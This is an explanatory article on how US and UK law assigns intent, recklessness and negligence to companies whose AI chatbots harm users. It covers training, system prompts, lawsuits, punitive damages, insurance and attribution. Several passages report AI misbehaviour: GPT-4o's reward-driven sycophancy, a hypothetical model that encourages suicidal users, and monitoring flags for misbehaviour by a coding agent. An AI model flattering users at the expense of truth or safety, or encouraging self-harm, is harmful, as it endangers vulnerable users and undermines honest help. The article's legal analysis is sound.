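# Corporate intent and negligence when AI models cause harm

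## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and who may be asked to answer for it

When an AI chatbot harms someone, the legal position of the company behind it depends largely on what the company wanted, what it knew and how much care it took. Take one harmful reply: a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the user falls ill. Suppose the company sells supplements and had instructed the model to talk people out of prescription drugs. Or suppose its testers had watched the model give this kind of advice, and the company released it anyway. Or suppose nobody at the company ever tested the model on medical questions. The user reads the same words each time, yet a court could find intent in the supplement seller, recklessness in the company that overrode its testers, and negligence in the one that never looked. (Some claims over defective products need no proof of fault at all.)

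Nobody can distinguish these companies by the chatbot's reply alone. Investigators have to review each step the company took to make the model and put it on the market, along with the records that each step normally leaves.

### The steps that shape a model's behaviour

A chatbot's replies come from a neural network that the developer has adjusted until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of text, so no programmer writes them in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, developers publish a summary of this training data. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and more than a billion images. The text came from the public web, partner companies, human writers and machine-made sources. The summary is mostly tick-boxes for size with a few lines of description, so an investigator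 could learn very little from it about why the model gave a particular reply. The developer's internal lists of sources and filtering rules would help more.

Fine-tuning turns this network into an assistant. OpenAI described its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty update to its model GPT-4o. Staff first train the network on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and the training system scores the responses on several "reward signals", then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

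In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or safety. Fine-tuning normally leaves records of the example responses, the instructions to human raters, the signals and their weights, and comparisons between candidate versions.

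Most large developers also write down how they want the model to behave. OpenAI first published its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, in 2024. It contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change, such as avoiding sycophancy. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company presents the document partly as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training covers every situation. So a reply that breaks the policy is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. But OpenAI says that a public target "helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and a lawyer can use it for that purpose.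 The date of the version matters because the text changes. OpenAI announced the latest revision, with five core values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.

The system prompt is a much more direct tool. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the company gives the model before the user's first message. Staff can change it within hours, without retraining the model. When OpenAI saw that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours from the Monday restoring the old model. The prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as writing that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". Saved versions of the prompt are the closest thing in this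 field to a written order, though a prompt can have effects that its author did not want.

Filters and monitoring systems operate outside the model. Filters block or reroute certain messages, while monitoring systems flag conversations or actions for review. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring also produces timestamped logs, which can show when a system raised a flag and whether anyone acted on it, though someone may have read a flag without acting on it.

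Product features also change a chatbot's behaviour. With memory switched on, a chatbot carries facts from one conversation into the next. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Design documents, default settings and release notes record choices about these features, and the user's own account may contain the stored memories.

A company tests a model before launching it. OpenAI says it uses automated tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on testing by expert staff, safety tests, attempts by insiders and outsiders to break the model, and A/B tests, in which a small share of real users gets the new version. In April 2025, the safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". A company's evaluation record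 consists of its test results and the decisions it based on them.

Someone then decides whether to release the model, and that decision usually leaves approvals, meeting notes and messages between staff. With GPT-4o, the test scores looked good and trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". OpenAI's account doesn't fit neatly with any of the three medicine examples. It says that nobody ordered the flattery and no launch test measured it, but that people inside the company had discussed the risk and some had sensed a problem. Because this is the company's own account, a plaintiff would want the underlying records.

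### Who brings a case, and what they must prove

Those records matter in several kinds of proceeding, and the amount of proof differs between them.

| Proceeding | Who brings it | Possible result | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private injury suit | The injured person or the family | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | More likely than not; often clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages |
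| State attorney general's civil suit | The state's chief legal officer | Court orders, civil penalties, sometimes damages | Usually more likely than not |
| Regulator's inquiry | An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Answers and documents, a report, perhaps a later enforcement case | None while the agency is only gathering information |
| Criminal investigation | Police and prosecutors | Charges, then conviction or acquittal | Beyond reasonable doubt at trial |

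"More likely than not" means anything better than an even chance. "Clear and convincing" means highly probable, and California requires it for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate the victim. A jury there could decide that a company probably ignored a known danger and award compensation but not punitive damages. "Beyond reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, is higher still, so a prosecutor's decision not to charge does not rule out a private claim on the same facts.

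Most of the cases against chatbot makers are private suits, but states are now suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more attorneys general sued it separately, each in a court of their own state. The eight used the same outside counsel, and their complaints share long identical passages. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' main charge is that OpenAI misled consumers with unfounded claims of safety, which does not depend on tracing one person's injury to one conversation. They want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving models, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). In response, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to parental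 controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. The states have some momentum, since Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, as *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes.

Proceedings can overlap. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI alongside the civil suit. In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into how chatbot makers limit harm to children, though such an inquiry is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

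Private plaintiffs can also sue without asking for money. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups seek only a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups allege that AI agents attacked outside computer systems.

Plaintiffs often sue others besides the developer. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors under the placeholder name John Doe. Lawyers use such placeholders when they expect to learn later who took part. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her sued both OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Being sued takes up a defendant's time and incurs legal fees, but it does not mean a court has found against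 them.

### The stages of a US civil case

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and which laws the defendant broke. Nobody has tested any of it at this point. The defendant may file an answer, and that is untested too. In its answer to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI attributed the death, so far as anything could be said to have caused it, to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Batt and Dinçer (2025) recount in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. (Both work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to file that case.)

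Many defendants first try to end the case without a trial, by filing a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California state court. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. A plaintiff who survives this stage can continue but has not yet proved anything. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that in May 2025, in the first such ruling in the teen chatbot cases, a federal judge let most claims go ahead against Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. OpenAI has also sought dismissal of a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

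Two defences can come up early because they could defeat a claim whatever the facts. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. According to Bloomberg Government, no company had invoked it in the chatbot cases as of October 2025. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case against Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant this protection. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will make lawsuits longer and costlier.

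The free-speech defence is that a chatbot's output is speech, so the First Amendment bars courts from awarding damages for it. In the Character.AI ruling, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". Cheddar reported that she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Discovery comes next, and it is the most important stage for questions of intent and knowledge. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify under oath. This is normally how outsiders obtain a company's reward settings, test results and staff messages. Records about chatbots can also surface in litigation that began over something else. Batt and Dinçer report that a New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to produce records about its AI chatbots in a case about the design of its social media platforms. Courts can also order disclosure sooner. In April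 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over a man's chat logs to the woman who says he was stalking her; she had sued only on 9 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters, and then there is no trial. One chatbot case has ended this way. The ABA Journal reported that in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was embezzling money. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's work to reduce false output. The ruling therefore drew on evidence about the company's conduct, but the case concerned a false statement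 that the journalist never published, which is far less serious than a death. Cases that survive summary judgment go to trial, where a jury usually decides the facts, unless the parties settle first. A settlement normally leaves fault undecided.

Few of the injury cases have come near that point. Seven of the ChatGPT suits were filed only in November 2025. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to place 12 suits in one coordinated proceeding, number 5431, and halted them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the proceeding. Other rulings have decided only where a case will be heard. A federal judge let one suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News'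 *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. At the start of December 2026 the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Until discovery produces more evidence, plaintiffs have to base their claims about the company's state of mind largely on chat logs, press reports, former employees and what OpenAI has chosen to publish about itself.

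## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The standard American definitions of fault come from two documents by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement (Third) of Torts summarises the law under which injured people sue. The Model Penal Code of 1962 is a template for criminal statutes, and many states have copied parts of it. Neither has legal force until a court or legislature adopts it, but lawyers in a chatbot case will usually argue using their definitions.

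### The definitions

Under section 1 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is "substantially certain to result". A person can act with the purpose of producing a result even when it is unlikely. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, give the example of a bad marksman who shoots at someone, hoping to kill but expecting to miss. If the shot kills the victim, he intended the death. A person can also intend a result they don't want, if they know it will follow from what they do. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo may regret the passengers' deaths, but in law he intended them because he knew the passengers would die.

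The Model Penal Code distinguishes two forms of intent. A person acts "purposely" if causing the result is their conscious object, and "knowingly" if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a reckless person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in their position. The precaution they failed to take must also have been so small a burden, compared with the danger, that the failure shows indifference. Henderson and Twerski, who call this "negligence with an attitude", argue that the person must actually be callous about other people's safety, though a jury can usually infer that from what the person knew. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Rapp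 writes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that the concept "has evaded precise judicial interpretation for two hundred years", so borderline cases are hard to predict.

Under section 3, negligence is a failure to use reasonable care. The main factors are how likely the harm was, how severe it could be, and how burdensome a precaution would have been. A company can be negligent without noticing the risk, or by noticing it and responding badly. Simons's *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* distinguishes "conduct negligence", which is creating an unreasonable risk, from "cognitive negligence", which is unreasonably failing to be aware of one. Cognitive negligence matters much more in criminal law than in tort law, which is mostly about conduct. The Model Penal Code also requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so a company may owe damages for a lapse that falls far short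 of a crime.

A company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied everything but the cosmetic features of a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had been wilfully blind and treated this as equivalent to knowledge, although it ranked wilful blindness just short of actual knowledge. It ranked recklessness lower, because recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk.

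*Global-Tech* was a patent case, so its rule doesn't automatically apply to injury suits. Wilful blindness also concerns facts that already exist, such as that a model encourages suicidal users. Even if a court must treat a company as knowing this, that doesn't mean the company knows a particular user will die.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that fast, inexpensive searches make corporate ignorance harder to excuse. If a company could have answered a question by quickly searching its own records, its decision not to search might support a finding of wilful blindness. This proposal is not settled law, and it leaves a gap because failing to search doesn't show that anyone suspected what the search would find.

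### A worked example

Suppose a company, Larkin, runs a chatbot that has two million conversations a year with distressed users. One in 10,000 of these goes badly, and one per cent of those 200 end in a death, so Larkin can expect two deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Larkin could spend $5 million a year on a fix that would prevent half the deaths.

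Judge Learned Hand gave a test for such choices in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Larkin's fix would prevent only half the deaths, so its $5 million cost should be compared with the $10 million of loss that it would prevent. The fix costs less, so Larkin should pay for it. If it cost $12 million, Larkin could reasonably refuse, even though $12 million is less than the total expected loss.

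The result depends on numbers that nobody will know exactly. If only one conversation in 20,000 went badly, the fix would prevent $5 million of loss and just break even. Larkin could argue that the burden also includes side effects, such as cutting off people who have nobody else to talk to. The families could reply that the calculation ignores the 198 bad conversations that didn't end in a death, some of which may have caused serious injuries. Judges usually ask jurors about "reasonable care" without giving them a formula, but lawyers on both sides will argue about these quantities.

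To win, a family would have to prove both negligence and that the fix would probably have saved their relative. A fix that prevents half the deaths would have given their relative exactly even odds of being saved, which falls just short of "more likely than not", so the family would need more specific evidence from the chat logs.

The cases in the table below have the same chatbot, expected deaths and cost of the fix, and differ only in what people at Larkin knew and wanted.

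| What people at Larkin knew or wanted | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Nobody estimated the risk, though a reasonable company would have | Negligence |
| Executives read the estimate of two deaths a year and turned down the fix to save money | Negligence, possibly recklessness |
| A manager strongly suspected that the model encouraged suicidal users, and cancelled the study that would have confirmed it | Wilful blindness about the model's behaviour |
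| Staff knew that one particular user was practically certain to die if the model carried on, and left it running | Intent, based on knowledge |
| An executive kept the fault in place in order to kill users | Intent, based on purpose |

The executives who read the estimate are the difficult case. They knew of the risk, but under the Restatement, recklessness also requires that the burden of the precaution be so small that refusing it shows indifference. Henderson and Twerski read the previous Restatement similarly: a reckless person must know that the risk is much greater than the burden of avoiding it. Larkin's fix would save twice what it costs, so its lawyers would call the refusal a poor decision rather than a callous one. If the fix had cost $50,000, it would have saved 200 times its cost, and that defence would fail. The families could answer that $5 million is a small sum to a large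 company, and that people who accept deaths to save it are indifferent by any ordinary standard. A jury could reasonably decide for either side.

The executives' reasons for turning down the fix matter too. If they had done so because Larkin's clinicians had good grounds to expect that it would cause more deaths than it prevented, even negligence would be doubtful.

The manager who cancelled the study might count as knowing how the model behaved. But the manager would then have known of a danger to users in general, which fits a finding of recklessness about the deaths better than one of intent.

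### Choosing a feature and choosing the harm

Plaintiffs often allege that an injury came from a company's "deliberate design choice". The phrase is ambiguous. Almost every product feature is deliberate in the sense that somebody decided to include it, but that doesn't mean anybody wanted the injury or knew it would happen.

Henderson and Twerski separate an act from its consequences. If someone throws a rock and it hits a tree, the throw was voluntary, but whether he intended to hit the tree depends on what he wanted or expected. If every voluntary act made its direct results intentional, they argue, the concept of intent would serve no purpose. They apply the same reasoning to products. Most product design cases involve "conscious design" choices by the manufacturer, and even well-designed products inevitably injure some people.

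Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts much more weight on the choices people make about a model's training goal, data, audience and safeguards. Through these choices, he traces every output back to a series of human intentions. He would grade each person's or company's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output itself.

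Hilbert gives the example of a US healthcare algorithm whose designers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, which biased the tool against Black patients. He attributes the bias to the choice of measure, not to malice. Under the Restatement, the designers intended to use that measure, but whether they were negligent about the bias depends on what they should have foreseen. Hilbert's method is a good way to find out who made which choice, but it can't establish intent in the sense tort law requires.

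Suppose Larkin had tuned its model to keep distressed users talking because longer conversations bring in more revenue. Larkin would have intended the longer conversations, but that does not show that it intended the deaths. A plaintiff could more easily prove intent by alleging a harm closer to the company's goal. If Larkin's staff wanted users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and a court accepts that dependence is itself an injury, then Larkin intended an injury. The parties would then dispute whether the dependence led to the death. A memo that sets a target for dependence is therefore much stronger evidence of intent than one that sets a target for longer conversations.

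### When someone is certain to be hurt

The families could also try to prove intent by arguing that Larkin's executives knew somebody would die because they had read the estimate. With two deaths expected a year, and assuming that the cases are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 86% in one year and above 99% over three years. Yet the chance that any single conversation will end in a death is one in a million. A court could call the harm "substantially certain" or very unlikely, depending on which of these figures it used.

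The ALI favours the narrower view in a comment on section 1. It would apply the substantial-certainty test only where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on "a particular victim", or on someone in a small group within a localised area. A railway company can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife maker can be sure that some customers will cut themselves, but in the ALI's view neither intends those injuries. The same reasoning clearly applies to Larkin's two million conversations.

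Henderson and Twerski defend a similar limit. Over a season, a professional baseball player is almost certain to hit a spectator with a foul ball, but he doesn't expect to do so with any given swing. They take the same view of an employer who permanently removes the safety guard from a machine, even though a worker is bound to get hurt eventually. They criticise an Ohio case, *Holtz v. Schott Pattern Works*, in which the court held that removing a guard raised a factual question about whether the employer had intended harm.

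One obvious objection to the limit is that it favours large-scale harm. Under it, a company that exposes 20 people to a danger, knowing that one will die, may have intended that death, but a company that exposes millions, knowing that two will die, has not intended those deaths. Paul LeBel argued in 1980 that injured consumers should be able to sue manufacturers for intentional harm, while manufacturers could defend a product by showing that its benefits outweighed its risks. Henderson and Twerski reject this because they think selling a product over a long period is too broad and unfocused an activity to count as intending the resulting injuries. LeBel's proposal would also make the claim much like negligence under a harsher name, because the court would weigh benefits against risks. The objection about scale still has some force, but recklessness and punitive damages seem to answer it better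 than a wider definition of intent would.

The limit is somewhat harder to apply to chatbots, because their makers can often see who is at risk. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users, which is not a small group in one place. But if a monitoring system flags one user and an employee reads the conversation, the company has information about a particular person. Even then, the employee would have to be practically certain that the user would come to harm. Since most people who talk about suicide do not die by it, recklessness will usually be the easier claim.

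### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

In criminal law, the defendant's mental state can determine the crime. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. In a civil case, a negligent company generally owes a victim's family the same compensation as a reckless one would. The company's mental state matters more when the family also seeks punitive damages.

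Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The statute defines each term:

- Malice is conduct that the defendant intends to injure the plaintiff, or "despicable conduct" with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety.
- Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects a person to cruel and unjust hardship, in conscious disregard of their rights.
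- Fraud is an intentional misrepresentation, deceit or concealment of an important fact, with the aim of depriving someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injuring them.

In California, a company pays punitive damages only if the wrongdoing involved an officer, director or "managing agent". If the victim died, the estate can claim punitive damages, but the relatives can't claim them for their own loss.

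If nobody at Larkin had estimated the risk, the estate would have little chance of winning punitive damages. The estate has a stronger case against the executives who read the estimate. Section 3294 doesn't mention the cost of precautions, so conscious disregard might be easier to prove against them than recklessness in the Restatement's sense. But the estate would also have to meet the higher standard of proof and persuade the jury that their conduct was despicable.

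*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) is the best-known case on conscious disregard. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. According to evidence at the trial, changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

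The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that figure. The court held that conscious disregard of customers' safety was enough for punitive damages, so the plaintiffs didn't have to show that Ford intended to hurt anyone. California made the test stricter in 1987, when it added the words "despicable" and "willful" and raised the standard of proof, so a plaintiff with Grimshaw's evidence would find it harder to win punitive damages today.

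Popular accounts of the case often feature a Ford cost memo. The memo estimated that an $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, so the benefits came to only $49.5 million.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that many people had misunderstood this memo. Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator to address fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Its figures covered cars across the American market, not just Pintos, and the $200,000 value for a death came from the regulator. The trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs use the memo to support punitive damages. The memo is therefore poor evidence of why Ford designed the Pinto as it did, and the court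 based its finding on the crash tests and the cheap fixes Ford had declined.

The memo essentially applied the Hand formula. By its figures, the change would have cost nearly three times what it saved, so under the formula, a company could reject it without being negligent. Jurors may still be appalled to see a company put a price on lives. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily when the companies had carried out a risk analysis.

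A careful company would estimate how many users its chatbot might harm, but a written estimate is also the best evidence that its executives knew of the risk. Larkin can't safely avoid making one, since failing to investigate may be negligent and deliberately avoiding the knowledge may be wilful blindness. Its best protection is probably to make the estimate and then act on it.

### Who pays: insurance for deliberate acts

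The label can also determine whether an insurer pays. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Insurance Code*), an insurer isn't liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", but the policyholder's negligence doesn't release it from liability. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* that courts read this exclusion into every policy, even one that doesn't mention it. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), a state appeals court applied the exclusion to deliberate conduct that the policyholder expected or intended to cause damage. Under that reading, Larkin would lose its cover if it had intended the deaths, but not if it had merely failed to estimate the risk. California also bars companies from insuring themselves against punitive damages.

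Meta lost its insurers' funding for its legal defence at a much earlier stage, before any court had decided what it intended. The insurers sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, for a ruling that they did not have to pay for its defence in several thousand lawsuits alleging that its platforms harm children. The policies covered injuries caused by an "occurrence", which both sides took to mean an accident. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court applied California law to this term. He had to decide whether the plaintiffs alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct and, if not, whether they alleged an additional, unforeseen event that might have caused the harm.

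The insurers argued that it was irrelevant whether Meta had meant to hurt anyone, because it had chosen its features on purpose and the alleged injuries followed from those choices. Meta replied that an unintended consequence could still be an accident. It distinguished a general awareness of risk from knowledge that harm is practically certain, and argued that harmful posts by users were outside events it couldn't have foreseen.

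Rennie ruled for the insurers. The negligence claims in the lawsuits did not entitle Meta to cover, because California courts consider the conduct that the plaintiffs allege rather than its legal label. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, on the plaintiffs' account, the effect on children was not "mere fortuity", because Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement.

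This test is much easier to meet than the tort definition of intent. A plaintiff alleging an intentional tort has to connect the company's purpose or knowledge to a consequence. To rule out an accident, the insurers only had to show that Meta's alleged acts were deliberate and that nothing unforeseen came between those acts and the injuries. Rennie's decision therefore isn't evidence that Meta meant to harm children. He decided the case on the meaning of "accident" and did not reach the insurers' other arguments, including the one about wilful acts under section 533.

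Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, citing a negligence verdict that a Los Angeles jury returned against it in late March 2026 (Hilbert notes that the jury also found "malice, oppression, or fraud"). Rennie refused in May, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He explained that he had considered only what the plaintiffs alleged, and that Meta could still contest its actual intent in the injury cases. He added that under California law, a company can be liable for negligence without having had an "accident" that its insurance covers. He cleared the way for an appeal, and in June Meta took the case to the Delaware Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

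A lawyer who wasn't involved in the case criticised the ruling in Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), saying that Delaware's courts were "hollowing out" the duty to defend. The criticism has some force because an insurer normally has to pay for a defence unless the complaint can "by no conceivable theory" raise an issue that the policy covers, and the plaintiffs suing Meta had pleaded negligence. Other courts may take a different view. Google will be able to argue its own coverage dispute in California, away from the judge who ruled against Meta, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*.

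For now, plaintiffs who stress a product's design face a trade-off. Their claims generally fall outside Section 230's protection for users' posts, but Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, points out that this approach also gives insurers grounds to refuse cover. This matters little if the defendant is as rich as Meta, but a family suing a start-up might win a large award that the company can't pay. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, warns that the Delaware ruling raises significant issues for software companies, and notes that specialist AI policies are only beginning to appear.

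Larkin's insurance cover might therefore depend on what the families allege in their complaint. If they allege only that Larkin chose to leave out the $5 million fix, its insurers could refuse to pay even for its lawyers. If they also allege that nobody had tested the model with distressed users, Larkin would have a better argument that some of its conduct was not strictly deliberate.

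## Whose knowledge and purpose count as the company's

Purpose, knowledge and conscious disregard are states of a person's mind, but a company may employ thousands of people. A court therefore needs a rule of attribution to decide when one person's act, knowledge or purpose counts as the company's. The choice of rule matters most when many people contributed to the harm and none of them is clearly to blame. Business ethicists call this the "many hands" problem (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*).

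Suppose a tester at Larkin finds that, after several hours of conversation, the model starts to encourage simulated users who talk about suicide. She records the result in a database. Another team increases the reward for replies that users like, which makes the problem worse. The head of product then approves the launch after reading a one-page summary with good average scores. A user dies after a conversation much like the ones in the test. The reward team hadn't seen the tester's result, the tester didn't know about the new reward, and the head of product, who made the decision, knew about neither.

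### What employees do and know

Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if nobody senior was at fault. If the reward team carelessly skipped a safety check, Larkin is liable for the resulting harm. The family can also argue that Larkin itself was negligent, because its launch process didn't get test results to the person who approved the launch.

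Similarly, American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's job. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code applies this to anything the employee should have passed on with ordinary care. Finding dangers was the tester's job, so Larkin arguably knew of the danger on the day the tester recorded it, even if nobody else ever opened the file. In a negligence case, this largely solves the family's problem of proving what Larkin knew.

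Employer liability doesn't solve a prosecutor's problem. The US Supreme Court extended it to crimes in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), but Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the rule still presupposes a guilty human whose intent can pass to the company. At Larkin, each of the three was careless at worst, so there is no guilty intent to pass on.

### From the directing mind to the senior manager

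British courts were much less willing to convict a company for what its employees did. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and charged a customer the full price. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the branch manager was another person, because only someone who was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director or very senior executive, counted as Tesco. This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, where the owner is more likely to have broken the law personally.

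Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then extended the new test to all offences from 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in running them. O'Melveny, a law firm, reports that the government's explanatory notes give someone with a significant role in human resources as an example of a senior manager. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, a person's real influence over decisions matters more than their job title. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) says that good compliance procedures are no defence for the company.

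Nobody knows yet how far down a company's hierarchy the test will reach. In February 2026, Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* reported that no publicised case had used even the 2023 version. The manager of one supermarket in a chain of hundreds would probably still fall outside the test.

Larkin's head of product would almost certainly count as a senior manager, and the leader of the reward team might. But one of them would have to commit the whole offence, including its mental element. A prosecutor can't combine the tester's knowledge with the head of product's approval. Corporate manslaughter, a statutory offence since 2007, is more promising for the prosecution. It requires a gross breach of a duty of care, and the way senior management organised the company's activities must have been a substantial part of that breach. A launch process that kept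 safety results from the person in charge could meet this test even if no one person knew all the facts.

### Managing agents and punitive damages

In California, an employer can owe compensation under ordinary employer liability, but it owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved. The leading case on the term "managing agent" is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Thomas White, who worked in a convenience store, testified for a former manager at an unemployment hearing. A zone manager, Lorraine Salla, then fired him, supposedly for taking a free soda. The jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

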